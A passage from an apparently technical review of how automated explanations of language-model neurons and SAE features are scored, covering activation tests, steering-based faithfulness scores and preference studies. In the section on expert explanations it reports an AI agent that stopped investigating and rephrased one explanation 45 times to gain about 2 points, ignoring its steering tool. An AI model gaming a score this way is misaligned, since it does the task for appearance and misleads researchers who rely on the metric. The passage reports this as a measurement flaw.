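The observational test treats an explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on everything the explanation describes and on nothing else. The researchers sampled 300 explanations from the top 0.6%, all of which had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each in a sentence, and the researchers checked whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron, and asked GPT-3.5 whether those words fit the explanation.

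The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall was 0.50. About a third of the examples that fit an explanation did not activate the neuron, and half of the activating examples did not fit the explanation. One neuron explained as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

These explanations had high simulation scores because the scoring passages rarely included such counterexamples. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" and has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's scoring set had five top passages and five random ones. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is

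1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

The explanation would almost always get a perfect score, even though half of what it describes leaves the neuron inactive.

The intervention test uses tasks that GPT-2 XL already solves perfectly, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". The researchers run the model on this base text, but give the chosen neurons the activations they have on a source text, such as "The year after 2000 is". If the neurons mediate the concept of a year, then

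output(base text, with the source's activations) = output(source text)

so the model should answer 2001. The score is the share of text pairs for which this holds.

Because a single neuron rarely carries a whole concept, Huang and colleagues changed many neurons at once. They chose common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, that cover 27% of the explanations. They tested the changes on tasks such as converting miles to kilometres, putting verbs in the right tense and naming a country's capital. For each task, they changed between 1% and 100% of the neurons, choosing them by GPT-4's explanations, by how well their activations tracked the concept, or at random.

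On most tasks, neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as random ones. On numbers, they had more effect than random neurons, but still far less than neurons whose activations tracked the concept. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked a concept best accounted for 80% of the causal effect. Changing a single neuron did not alter the model's behaviour on any task tested.

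The best selection method also relied on activations, so activations can be a useful guide to what neurons do. The observational test had already shown that the explanations described the activations poorly, and this seems to be the main reason they failed.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, and researchers have largely moved from explaining neurons to explaining SAE features. Later studies still test activations and effects separately, but they usually measure effects by steering the model while it generates text freely. Some also use a feature's effects to write its explanation.

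### Descriptions based on output

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, proposed two ways to describe what a feature does. VocabProj uses only the model's weights. It computes

w = W·LayerNorm(d)

where d is the feature's direction, LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies before its last step, and W is the matrix that converts activations into a score for every token. The entries of w show which tokens the feature makes more or less likely. An explainer, GPT-4o mini, then reads the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens and writes a description.

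In TokenChange, researchers run the model on 32 random prompts, with and without the feature held at a high activation, and average the change in each token's score. The explainer then describes the tokens whose scores changed most.

Output-based descriptions can add information that activating texts don't provide. One feature activates mainly on text about competition in business, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. This suggests that the feature helps the model produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". In a sample of 100 features, the output-based description was similar to the activation-based one for 41%. It described another aspect of the feature for 23% and a more general concept for another 23%. For the remaining 13%, the two descriptions were not clearly related.

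Producing output-based descriptions also takes two to three orders of magnitude less computation, because researchers don't need to search a large body of text for activating examples. Researchers can also use them for features for which such a search finds nothing. With prompts based on VocabProj and TokenChange, Gur-Arieh and colleagues activated 576 features that had seemed never to activate.

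*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) applies a similar idea to images. The researchers give a model a blank white image, add a feature's direction to the activations of the model's vision component, and ask the model to describe the image. Since the image is blank, the description should mostly reflect the feature.

### Matching a description to steered text

To test whether a description captures a feature's effect, Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a judge match it to text from the steered model:

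1. The model continues three short prompts, such as "I think", at four steering strengths, which produces a set of 12 texts.
2. The researchers repeat this with two other features, chosen at random.
3. The judge, GPT-4o mini, reads the description and all three sets, and picks the set that came from the described feature.

This matching test has a correct answer, unlike a head-to-head judgment, and random guessing would be right a third of the time. If the judge favours whichever set comes first, its accuracy falls, but the bias doesn't give one explainer false wins as it can in a head-to-head test.

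For comparison, the researchers ran an input test. Gemini 1.5 Pro read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five.

In the main results, which cover features from Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models, activation-based descriptions did better on the input test and output-based ones did better on the output test, often by wide margins. Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence usually did best. The table shows the share of descriptions that passed each test for two other sets of SAE features, where the advantage of output-based descriptions was smaller. The margins of error are two to three percentage points.

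| Description | Llama-3.1 8B, input test | Llama-3.1 8B, output test | GPT-2 small, input test | GPT-2 small, output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on activating text | 56.4% | 49.6% | 44.4% | 44.1% |
| VocabProj | 20.2% | 48.2% | 23.7% | 42.8% |
| TokenChange | 25.4% | 53.1% | 25.4% | 43.4% |
| Written from all three kinds of evidence | 62.7% | 51.6% | 60.4% | 47.2% |
| All three descriptions joined together | 39.1% | 55.5% | 42.4% | 46.9% |

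The output-based descriptions did much worse on the input test and had little or no advantage on the output test. For another set of GPT-2 features, all the output scores were between 34% and 41%, not far above chance.

Even the best output scores are lower than they look. If the judge either recognises the right set or guesses, a score of 55.5% means that it recognised the set for only

(0.555 − 0.333)/(1 − 0.333) ≈ 33%

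of the features. The figure would probably be lower still if the other two features were similar to the described one instead of random.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked the judge, GPT-4o mini, against three graduate students on 100 features, using VocabProj descriptions. For each student, they tested whether the model agreed with the other two about as well as that student did, with a small allowance in the model's favour. The model passed for all three students (p = 0.03). It also did better than the students at the task, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of noticing subtle changes across many texts. A weak judge is therefore unlikely to be the only reason for the low scores, although GPT-4o mini is now an old model and a current one might do better.

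Six graduate students also rated how well descriptions of 100 Gemma-2 features captured what activates each feature and, separately, how well they captured its effect on the output. Activation-based descriptions scored higher than VocabProj's on activation and lower on output effect, and descriptions from combined evidence scored highest on both. Asking people only which description is better would hide this difference, and the winner could depend on whether each person was thinking about activation or output.

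### The faithfulness score

Unlike the matching test, which needs text from other features, the faithfulness score in *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) needs only the feature itself. The other three parts of the framework are clarity, responsiveness and purity.

The model continues 50 random texts by 30 tokens each, at seven settings of the feature. For a neuron, the researchers multiply its activation by −50, −10, −1, 0, 1, 10 or 50. For an SAE feature, which is usually inactive, they multiply its highest known activation instead. A language model then rates whether each continuation expresses the concept in the explanation. If R is the share that does so at a given setting and R₀ is the share when the feature is at zero, then

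faithfulness = max(highest R − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

A score of 0 means that no setting made the concept more common, and 1 means that at some setting it appeared in every continuation.

Suppose the explanation is "rivers". With the feature at zero, 2 of the 50 continuations mention rivers, so R₀ is 0.04. At a factor of 10, 20 of them do, and at 50 only 14 do, because much of the text has become unreadable. The other settings make little difference. The score is

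(0.40 − 0.04)/(1 − 0.04) = 0.375

Because the score is the highest of several shares, chance alone can make it positive. If steering had no effect and 4% of continuations mentioned rivers at every setting, the average score would still be about 0.04. The bias is smaller for concepts that almost never appear by chance.

Scores for real features have been low. Puri and colleagues found averages of about 0.01 to 0.03 for neurons in Gemma-2-2B and 0.13 to 0.19 for SAE features in most of their tests. In one comparison, lists of the tokens that a feature promotes scored 0.29, while descriptions from activating text scored 0.21. But the token lists scored only 0.38 for clarity, against 0.57 for the researchers' own descriptions. As in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' study, descriptions based on output were better at capturing what a feature does but worse at capturing what activates it.

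Later studies have used the same score with different settings. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a study of feature descriptions in a structured notation, used ten texts and factors of 0, 1, 10 and 100. With so few texts, the "rivers" explanation would score between 0.06 and 0.07 on average by chance, so faithfulness scores from different papers are not directly comparable. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found low faithfulness for every method they tested, including their own.

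Paulo and colleagues proposed another causal score, which measures how much easier it is to guess the explanation after reading steered text:

S = average of [log p(explanation | steered text) − log p(explanation | normal text)]

Here p is the probability that a language model gives to the explanation. If steering raises this probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, S is log 10, or about 2.3. Explanations of trained SAE features scored higher than both random explanations and explanations of untrained SAE features. This is encouraging because predictive scores often fail to distinguish trained SAEs from random ones.

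Paulo and colleagues also found a slight negative correlation between this score and the fuzzing score. Features whose activations were hard to describe tended to have effects that were easier to describe. For example, one feature made the model write words about reputation, but the texts that activated it had no simple pattern. The result shows that a low predictive score is a poor reason to dismiss a feature as meaningless. It doesn't show that better explanations of activations are worse explanations of effects, because the two scores applied to different explanations, one written from activations and one from effects.

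### Interpretability and steering in 90 SAEs

Researchers often want explanations to help them choose features to steer. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs with better predictive scores are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models with two to nine billion parameters, using five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity (how few features are active at once).

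Their interpretability score was the accuracy of a detection test. For steering, a judge rated the steered model's answers from 0 to 2 on whether they contained the concept (C), followed the user's instruction (I) and were fluent (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the ratings:

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. An answer full of the right concept but rated 0 for fluency scores 0 overall.

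The researchers compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Across all 90 SAEs, τ was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419). Ignoring ties, the SAE with the better interpretability score was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated.

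The relation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a τ of 0.54. Among SAEs with many active features, τ was slightly negative but not significantly different from zero.

Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed how confident the model was about its next token. This improved steering scores by 52.52% compared with the best earlier selection method, but interpretability and steering were no longer correlated (τ of about 0). This may be partly because selecting strong features left smaller differences between SAEs.

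This study compared SAEs, not competing explanations of the same feature. Predictive scores could be weakly related to steering performance across SAEs because some features are easy to explain but have little effect, even if every explanation is accurate. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using predictive scores to choose an SAE for steering than against using them to choose an explanation.

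### The limits of steering

No single steering strength is right for every test. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), a study of visual features, found that amplifying a feature affected the target most selectively at fairly low strengths, and that stronger amplification changed other features more. Negative steering, however, was more selective at higher strengths.

The usual solution is to give every intervention the same overall effect on the model's predictions. Paulo and colleagues measure this effect by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

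KL = Σ p_normal(t) · log(p_normal(t)/p_steered(t))

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens t. Gur-Arieh and colleagues adjusted the strength for each feature to reach a KL divergence of 0.25 or 0.5. Without such a limit, an intervention could force the model to repeat one word, which would make its effect very easy to describe but say little about the feature's normal role.

Strong steering also produces gibberish. At a KL divergence of 1, steering a feature described as being about purchasing made the model write "purchase" over and over. A judge looking for the concept would count this as a success, and Puri and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't check whether the text is grammatical or meaningful. Wang and colleagues' steering score penalises such text. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated their matching test on 800 features with stronger steering, more of the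 text was degenerate but the results were similar, so their main findings don't seem to depend on the exact strength.

Even readable steered text may not reflect normal behaviour, because steering can put the model in a state that ordinary text would never produce. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind an AI assistant's personas, therefore draws conclusions only about the direction and consistency of an effect, not its size. It also requires the effect to appear with and without random sampling of the model's output.

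Features can overlap, which is a greater problem for ablation than for steering because steering adds a signal instead of removing one. If five features all encode that a text is in French, removing one may change nothing because the other four remain. Golimblevskaia and colleagues think redundancy also limits steering in their tests, and suggest intervening on groups of features or whole circuits. Huang and colleagues' experiments support this idea, since changing a single neuron did nothing while changing many altered the output. But a group test can't show which of the group's explanations is right.

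Some features have little visible effect on the output. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that features in early layers rarely affect the output directly, which makes sense if they mainly supply information to later layers. Other features suppress a concept. If a neuron makes the model less likely to mention rivers, and only 4% of texts already mention them, the drop would be hard to detect in 50 continuations. A low causal score can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, that the effect is too small to see, or that the feature works through other features. A high score is easier to interpret, as long as the steered text is readable.

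Causal tests also require more compute. With 50 texts, seven settings and 30 tokens per continuation, scoring faithfulness requires generating 10,500 tokens per feature and having another model rate 350 texts. An SAE with a million features would require more than ten billion generated tokens. Puri and colleagues reduce this by testing only features with clarity and responsiveness of at least 0.5, but this rule would exclude features like the reputation feature, whose effect is clearer than its activations.

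Researchers can save compute by estimating each feature's effect first and steering only the most promising features. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared a linear estimate of each feature's effect with a coefficient from a classifier trained on activations. For small amounts of steering, the linear estimate was closer to the real effect than the coefficient was in all 380 cases. Even when the researchers steered features as far as their highest observed activation, the estimate nearly always had the right direction. These estimates don't show whether an explanation describes the effect correctly, so researchers still need to compare the explanation with the model's output.

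## Where preference judgments remain useful

Predictive and causal scores measure whether an explanation is accurate, but people also have to read it. An explanation could predict a feature's activations perfectly and still be too long or obscure to use, and neither kind of score would reveal the problem. This is the best argument for asking readers which explanation they prefer. It relies on the fourth premise, that judges prefer what the users of explanations need.

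### Preferred plans and helpful plans

A large test of this premise used problem-solving plans rather than feature explanations. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had 126 people answer 300 maths and trivia questions. For each question, people saw two step-by-step plans written by language models and chose the one they thought would help more. They then received one of the two at random and tried to answer the question with it. The researchers counted a plan as more helpful if people answered more accurately and quickly with it, after adjusting for each person's skill.

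The plan most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions. With 150 questions of each kind, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so both results are compatible with guessing. Noise may explain part of this, because each plan had only about seven attempts on average. But people also did about as well with the plan they rejected as with the one they chose.

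Some flaws appeared only when people used the plan. For a question about the film director Andrew Stanton, one plan asked for his "major films" and the other for his "biggest box office hit". People preferred the second, but some typed its wording into the search tool and landed on an irrelevant page. Accuracy was 67% with the preferred plan and 100% with the other. The label "birds" could mislead in the same way for a neuron that responds only to birds in flight, because the label looks correct until someone uses it to predict an activation.

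Judging a three-word label is probably easier than predicting how a search tool will behave, so preferences may be a better guide to labels than to plans. Balepur and colleagues think preferences still matter because people should have some say in the help they get. But their results show that a preference for a text is weak evidence that it helps.

People's preferences also depend on their situation. In *From Facts to Foils* (2025), people compared explanations of a smart home's behaviour. They found causal explanations easier to understand, but often preferred the information in explanations of what would have changed the outcome. Under time pressure, they leaned towards the causal ones. Asking only "which is better?" would mix clarity with usefulness, so a study of feature explanations should ask about each separately.

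### An audit of automatic explanations

An audit by Parkhamchuk and Payne gives a rough idea of how many bad explanations only a reader would notice. They examined the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, with explanations from Delphi, EleutherAI's open pipeline. An explanation had to cover most of the feature's activations, take no more than two short sentences, hold up on edge cases, have clear boundaries and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Nineteen of the 50 failed:

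- 7 were too broad or too narrow.
- 7 described the feature's inputs when its effect on the output was the better explanation.
- 2 were false. One said "short substrings" for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u".
- 3 were unclear or too long.

One of the last three used 89 words to list days of the week and other markers of time. Parkhamchuk and Payne's own six-word version is "temporal information in formal event announcements".

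Good predictive and causal tests could in principle catch the other 16 failures. They may miss the three unclear or long explanations, because a language model may have no trouble applying an 89-word list. If a clearer or shorter version predicts the activations equally well, only a reader's preference will separate the two. Preferences are therefore useful here, but only for 3 of the 50 explanations. These figures also depend on the judgment of the researchers who wrote the criteria.

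### Why the experts scored badly

Parkhamchuk and Payne then compared three explainers on 27 features: Delphi; an agent that could test its own hypotheses; and a group of human interpretability experts, who could try out prompts and steer the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automatic explanations and scored all of them. The embedding score measures how close an explanation is in meaning to the passages that activate the feature.

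| Measure | Experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Features won | 1 | 13 | 13 |

The audit's summary compares 58% for the experts with 82% and 84% for the automatic methods, but the 58% is a detection score and the other two are averages. The experts' average was 68%, still well below the automatic methods.

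Parkhamchuk and Payne nevertheless consider the experts' explanations better, and argue that the scorer penalises careful qualifications. Their clearest example is a feature that Delphi explained as "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The experts scored 59% for writing that it responds to "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and to "to" in "to date".

The scorer must have misapplied the experts' explanation, probably by rejecting passages it plainly covers. Both explanations cover every passage that contains "so far", so a scorer that applied them correctly would accept those passages under either one. The experts' explanation could then lose points only on inactive passages that contain "thus far" or "to date". If the test had equal numbers of active and inactive passages, about 82% of the inactive ones would need to contain one of those phrases to bring the score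 down to 59%, which is not plausible.

Random inactive passages rarely expose a label that is too broad, so detection scoring also does little to reward explainers for precise labels. EleutherAI describes a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Adding that condition to the label "the word 'stop'" would hardly raise its detection score, and if the extra words cause even occasional scorer errors, the more accurate label will score lower.

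Another of the experts' explanations, that a feature anticipates a next token related to applications, scored 55% to Delphi's 85.5% because the wrong test was used. The explanation describes an effect on the output, so a causal score would have been the fair way to check it.

These examples don't prove that the experts' explanations were better overall. The experts wrote to satisfy Parkhamchuk and Payne's criteria, and the same criteria then served as the standard of quality. No independent readers compared the explanations without knowing who had written them. One expert explanation, about grammatical words in unusual uses, scored only 30.5% on detection. An uninformative explanation should score about 50% on a balanced test, so confusion alone doesn't easily account for this result. Parkhamchuk and Payne say that the explanation held up when they tested it by hand, but it may still have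 been wrong.

Another suggested cause is that many SAE features have no clean one-sentence explanation, which would limit every explainer's score. The best scores were indeed lower for features whose activations were spread over many different tokens. But the experts' low scores are weak evidence for such a limit, because they could also come from a scorer that can't use what the experts wrote.

The agent's behaviour is better evidence that the scores reward the wrong things. On one feature, it stopped investigating and rephrased its explanation 45 times to gain about 2 percentage points. It also rarely used its steering tool, because describing a feature's effects didn't raise its score. A simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one beat both the agent and Delphi.

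### Questions with a right answer

One way to settle the disagreement would be to test whether the experts' or Delphi's explanations better help people predict activations. *SAEExplainer*, a paper about a model trained to explain SAE features, reports a human study of this kind. A person read one explanation and two passages, one that strongly activated the feature and one that was similar in meaning but didn't activate it at all. The person then had to pick the activating passage. The study hid the names of the explainers and randomised the order of the passages.

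Three people each judged 50 features, so guessing would give an average of 25 correct answers. The last column shows the share of features for which the explanation must have revealed the answer, assuming people guessed on the rest.

| Explainer | Average correct out of 50 | Share correct | Share after removing guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEExplainer | 43.67 | 87% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.67 | 81% | 63% |
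| GPT-5 | 37.33 | 75% | 49% |
| Activation Oracles | 31.67 | 63% | 27% |
| Neuronpedia's default | 31.00 | 62% | 24% |

SAEExplainer's lead over Neuronpedia's default explanations is too large to be chance. The order of SAEExplainer and Claude is uncertain, because SAEExplainer leads by three features in 50 and the standard error of that difference is about two features, even if all 150 judgments per explainer were independent. However, an automatic test also ranked SAEExplainer first and Claude second in all six model layers tested. In that test, a language model wrote new sentences from each explanation, and the ranking was based on how often those sentences activated the feature.

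Position bias can't create a false winner here, as in the matching tests on steered text. The scores also show that people often had to guess when given Neuronpedia's default explanations, which a win rate would have hidden.

However, the activating passage always came from the top of the activation range, so an explanation that is too narrow can still get a perfect score. Drawing these passages from the whole range would fix this.

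Other studies use similar questions. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) score descriptions of features in a medical search system by asking whether the feature will activate on a given text. In *From Activation to Intervention*, a language model uses an explanation to pick which of two images activates a visual feature more, with 5,000 pairs for each combination of image set and vision model. The explanation can be text or example images, so the test can show which explains features better.

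### Preference pairs without opinions

SAEExplainer's training also uses preferences, but they come from activations and not from a judge's opinion. The method builds pairs of explanations as follows:

1. The explainer writes six candidate explanations of a feature.
2. Another language model writes four short texts from each candidate.
3. The researchers run the texts through the model they are studying. A candidate's score is the highest activation that any of its four texts produces.
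4. The candidate with the highest score becomes the preferred explanation. The rejected one is normally the best of those that score at least 15% lower.

The rejected explanation is usually almost right, so the explainer learns more from it than from an obviously bad one. For example, one feature responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. A plausible existing explanation was that it responds to third-person verbs ending in "-s", but a text written from that explanation produced an activation of zero. A text written from SAEExplainer's explanation produced 12.44, about four times the feature's highest recorded value.

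The pairs then go into direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard training method that makes a model more likely to write the preferred text. It assigns the preferred explanation w a probability of beating the rejected explanation l:

P(w beats l) = σ(β · [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), π is the probability that the explainer gives to a text, π₀ is the same probability before training, and β is a constant. Training pushes P towards 1. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with (π/π₀)^β as the strength of each text.

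Replacing opinions with activations removes the judge's biases, but any flaws in the activation score carry over to the pairs. The score requires only one of the four texts to activate the feature strongly, so for the dog neuron, "golden retriever" would score as high as "dog", and "animal" would too if one of its four examples happened to be a dog. The researchers saw a related trade-off when they raised the number of candidates from two to ten. The explanations became better at producing activating texts but worse at matching the output of the steered model. They suggest that selecting for the strongest activation narrows the meaning of the explanations.

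### What an explanation is worth to a decision

Picking the right passage shows that an explanation is informative, but the information may not help with anything the reader has to do. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose valuing an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision. Their method requires researchers to specify the possible states of the world s, the available actions a, and the utility u(a, s) of each action in each state.

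Without any information, the best a person can do is choose the action with the highest average utility:

R₀ = max over a of E[u(a, s)]

With a piece of information V, the person can choose a different action for each value v that it takes:

R_V = E over v of [max over a of E[u(a, s) | V = v]]

The value of the information is the difference, R_V − R₀.

Suppose an auditor has to say whether a language model's training data included abusive comments, and half of all models were trained on such data. Guessing is right 50% of the time. Suppose also that a feature labelled "insults" is active in 80% of the models trained on abusive comments and 20% of the others. An auditor who relies on the feature will be right 80% of the time, so the feature's value is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30.

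This is the value to an ideal reasoner who already knows how often the feature goes with each kind of training. The label itself makes no difference to such a reasoner. If it were "weather" instead of "insults", the feature would be just as informative and the value would still be 0.30. A human auditor would probably ignore a feature called "weather", so the quality of the label affects only what real readers do. Guo and colleagues measure this separately, as the behavioural value:

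(average utility of readers with the explanation) − (average utility of readers without it)

One test of the method was an audit of two small language models, one trained on toxic comments and the other on non-toxic comments. Another language model, Qwen3-14B, made the decisions in place of a person. In each trial, it saw an input and a continuation and had to identify which of the two models had written the continuation. In some trials, it also saw descriptions of the one to five most important SAE features.

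Giving the simulated reader, Qwen3-14B, one or two feature descriptions did not improve its accuracy. Three raised it by 0.02, four by 0.03 and five by 0.04 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.05). For an ideal reasoner, the first three features already contained nearly all the useful information, so the simulated reader left most of it unused. Better wording or training the reader might have helped, but the experiment can't separate the two. People might have done better or worse than Qwen3-14B.

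The comparison with readers who have no explanation is the most useful part of this approach for preference studies. In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, AI agents predicted how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that had only the transcript. Someone could still have preferred one tool's output to another's, even though neither tool improved the predictions.

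Decision-based evaluation requires a decision with a known right answer, and much interpretability work doesn't involve one. A researcher browsing thousands of features is mostly looking for ones to study more closely. Labels that the researcher can understand at a glance help with this, and asking readers is a reasonable way to identify them.

### A design that combines the tests

Preferences are safest when both explanations have already passed a test of accuracy. A study could work like this:

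1. **State the use.** Decide whether the explanations are for predicting activations, choosing features to steer or browsing, and recruit readers who do that work.
2. **Test accuracy.** Score each explanation on new passages from the whole activation range, including inactive passages that nearly fit. Use a causal test for any claim about the feature's effect on the output.
3. **Exclude failures.** Remove an explanation if it does no better than one written for a different feature, and report how many each explainer loses.
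4. **Ask readers.** For features with two surviving explanations, ask which is clearer and, separately, which is more useful for the stated purpose. Hide the sources and put both texts in the same format.
5. **Report the details.** Show half the readers each order, and give the win rates by order and by which text was longer.

In the last step, using a regression to correct for length could remove preferences that the study is meant to measure. Once both explanations have passed the accuracy test, brevity is part of what makes one clearer, and a reader may prefer six words to 89 for that reason. Reporting the length of each explanation lets others see whether one explainer wins only by writing less.

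The number of exclusions matters as much as the win rate. Suppose two explainers each describe 200 features. A's explanations pass the accuracy test for 160 features and B's for 120, and both pass for 100. Readers find B's explanation clearer for 60 of those 100. A study that reported only the 60% win rate would make B look better, although A explains 40 more features accurately. A team with both explainers could use B's text for the 60 features where readers prefer it and the 20 where only B passes, and A's for another 100, which would cover 180 features.

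The accuracy test can also be wrong. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the scorer, a strict cut-off on detection scores would have rejected many of the experts' explanations in Parkhamchuk and Payne's study, including the one for "so far". A lenient cut-off, several random draws of passages and a stronger scorer would reduce this risk. Researchers could also test a sample of the rejected explanations with people, using the two-passage question from the SAEExplainer study, to see whether people can use explanations that the scorer could not.

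Avrahamy and colleagues came close to this design with ROTATE. Before comparing finished descriptions, they tested the descriptions of each neuron's components. A language model wrote 40 texts that matched a component's description and 40 that didn't, and the description passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more. Between 46% and 71% passed, depending on the model and layer, and each finished description combines many components. The win rates would have been much easier to interpret if the finished descriptions had gone through the same test and the judge had chosen only between those that passed.
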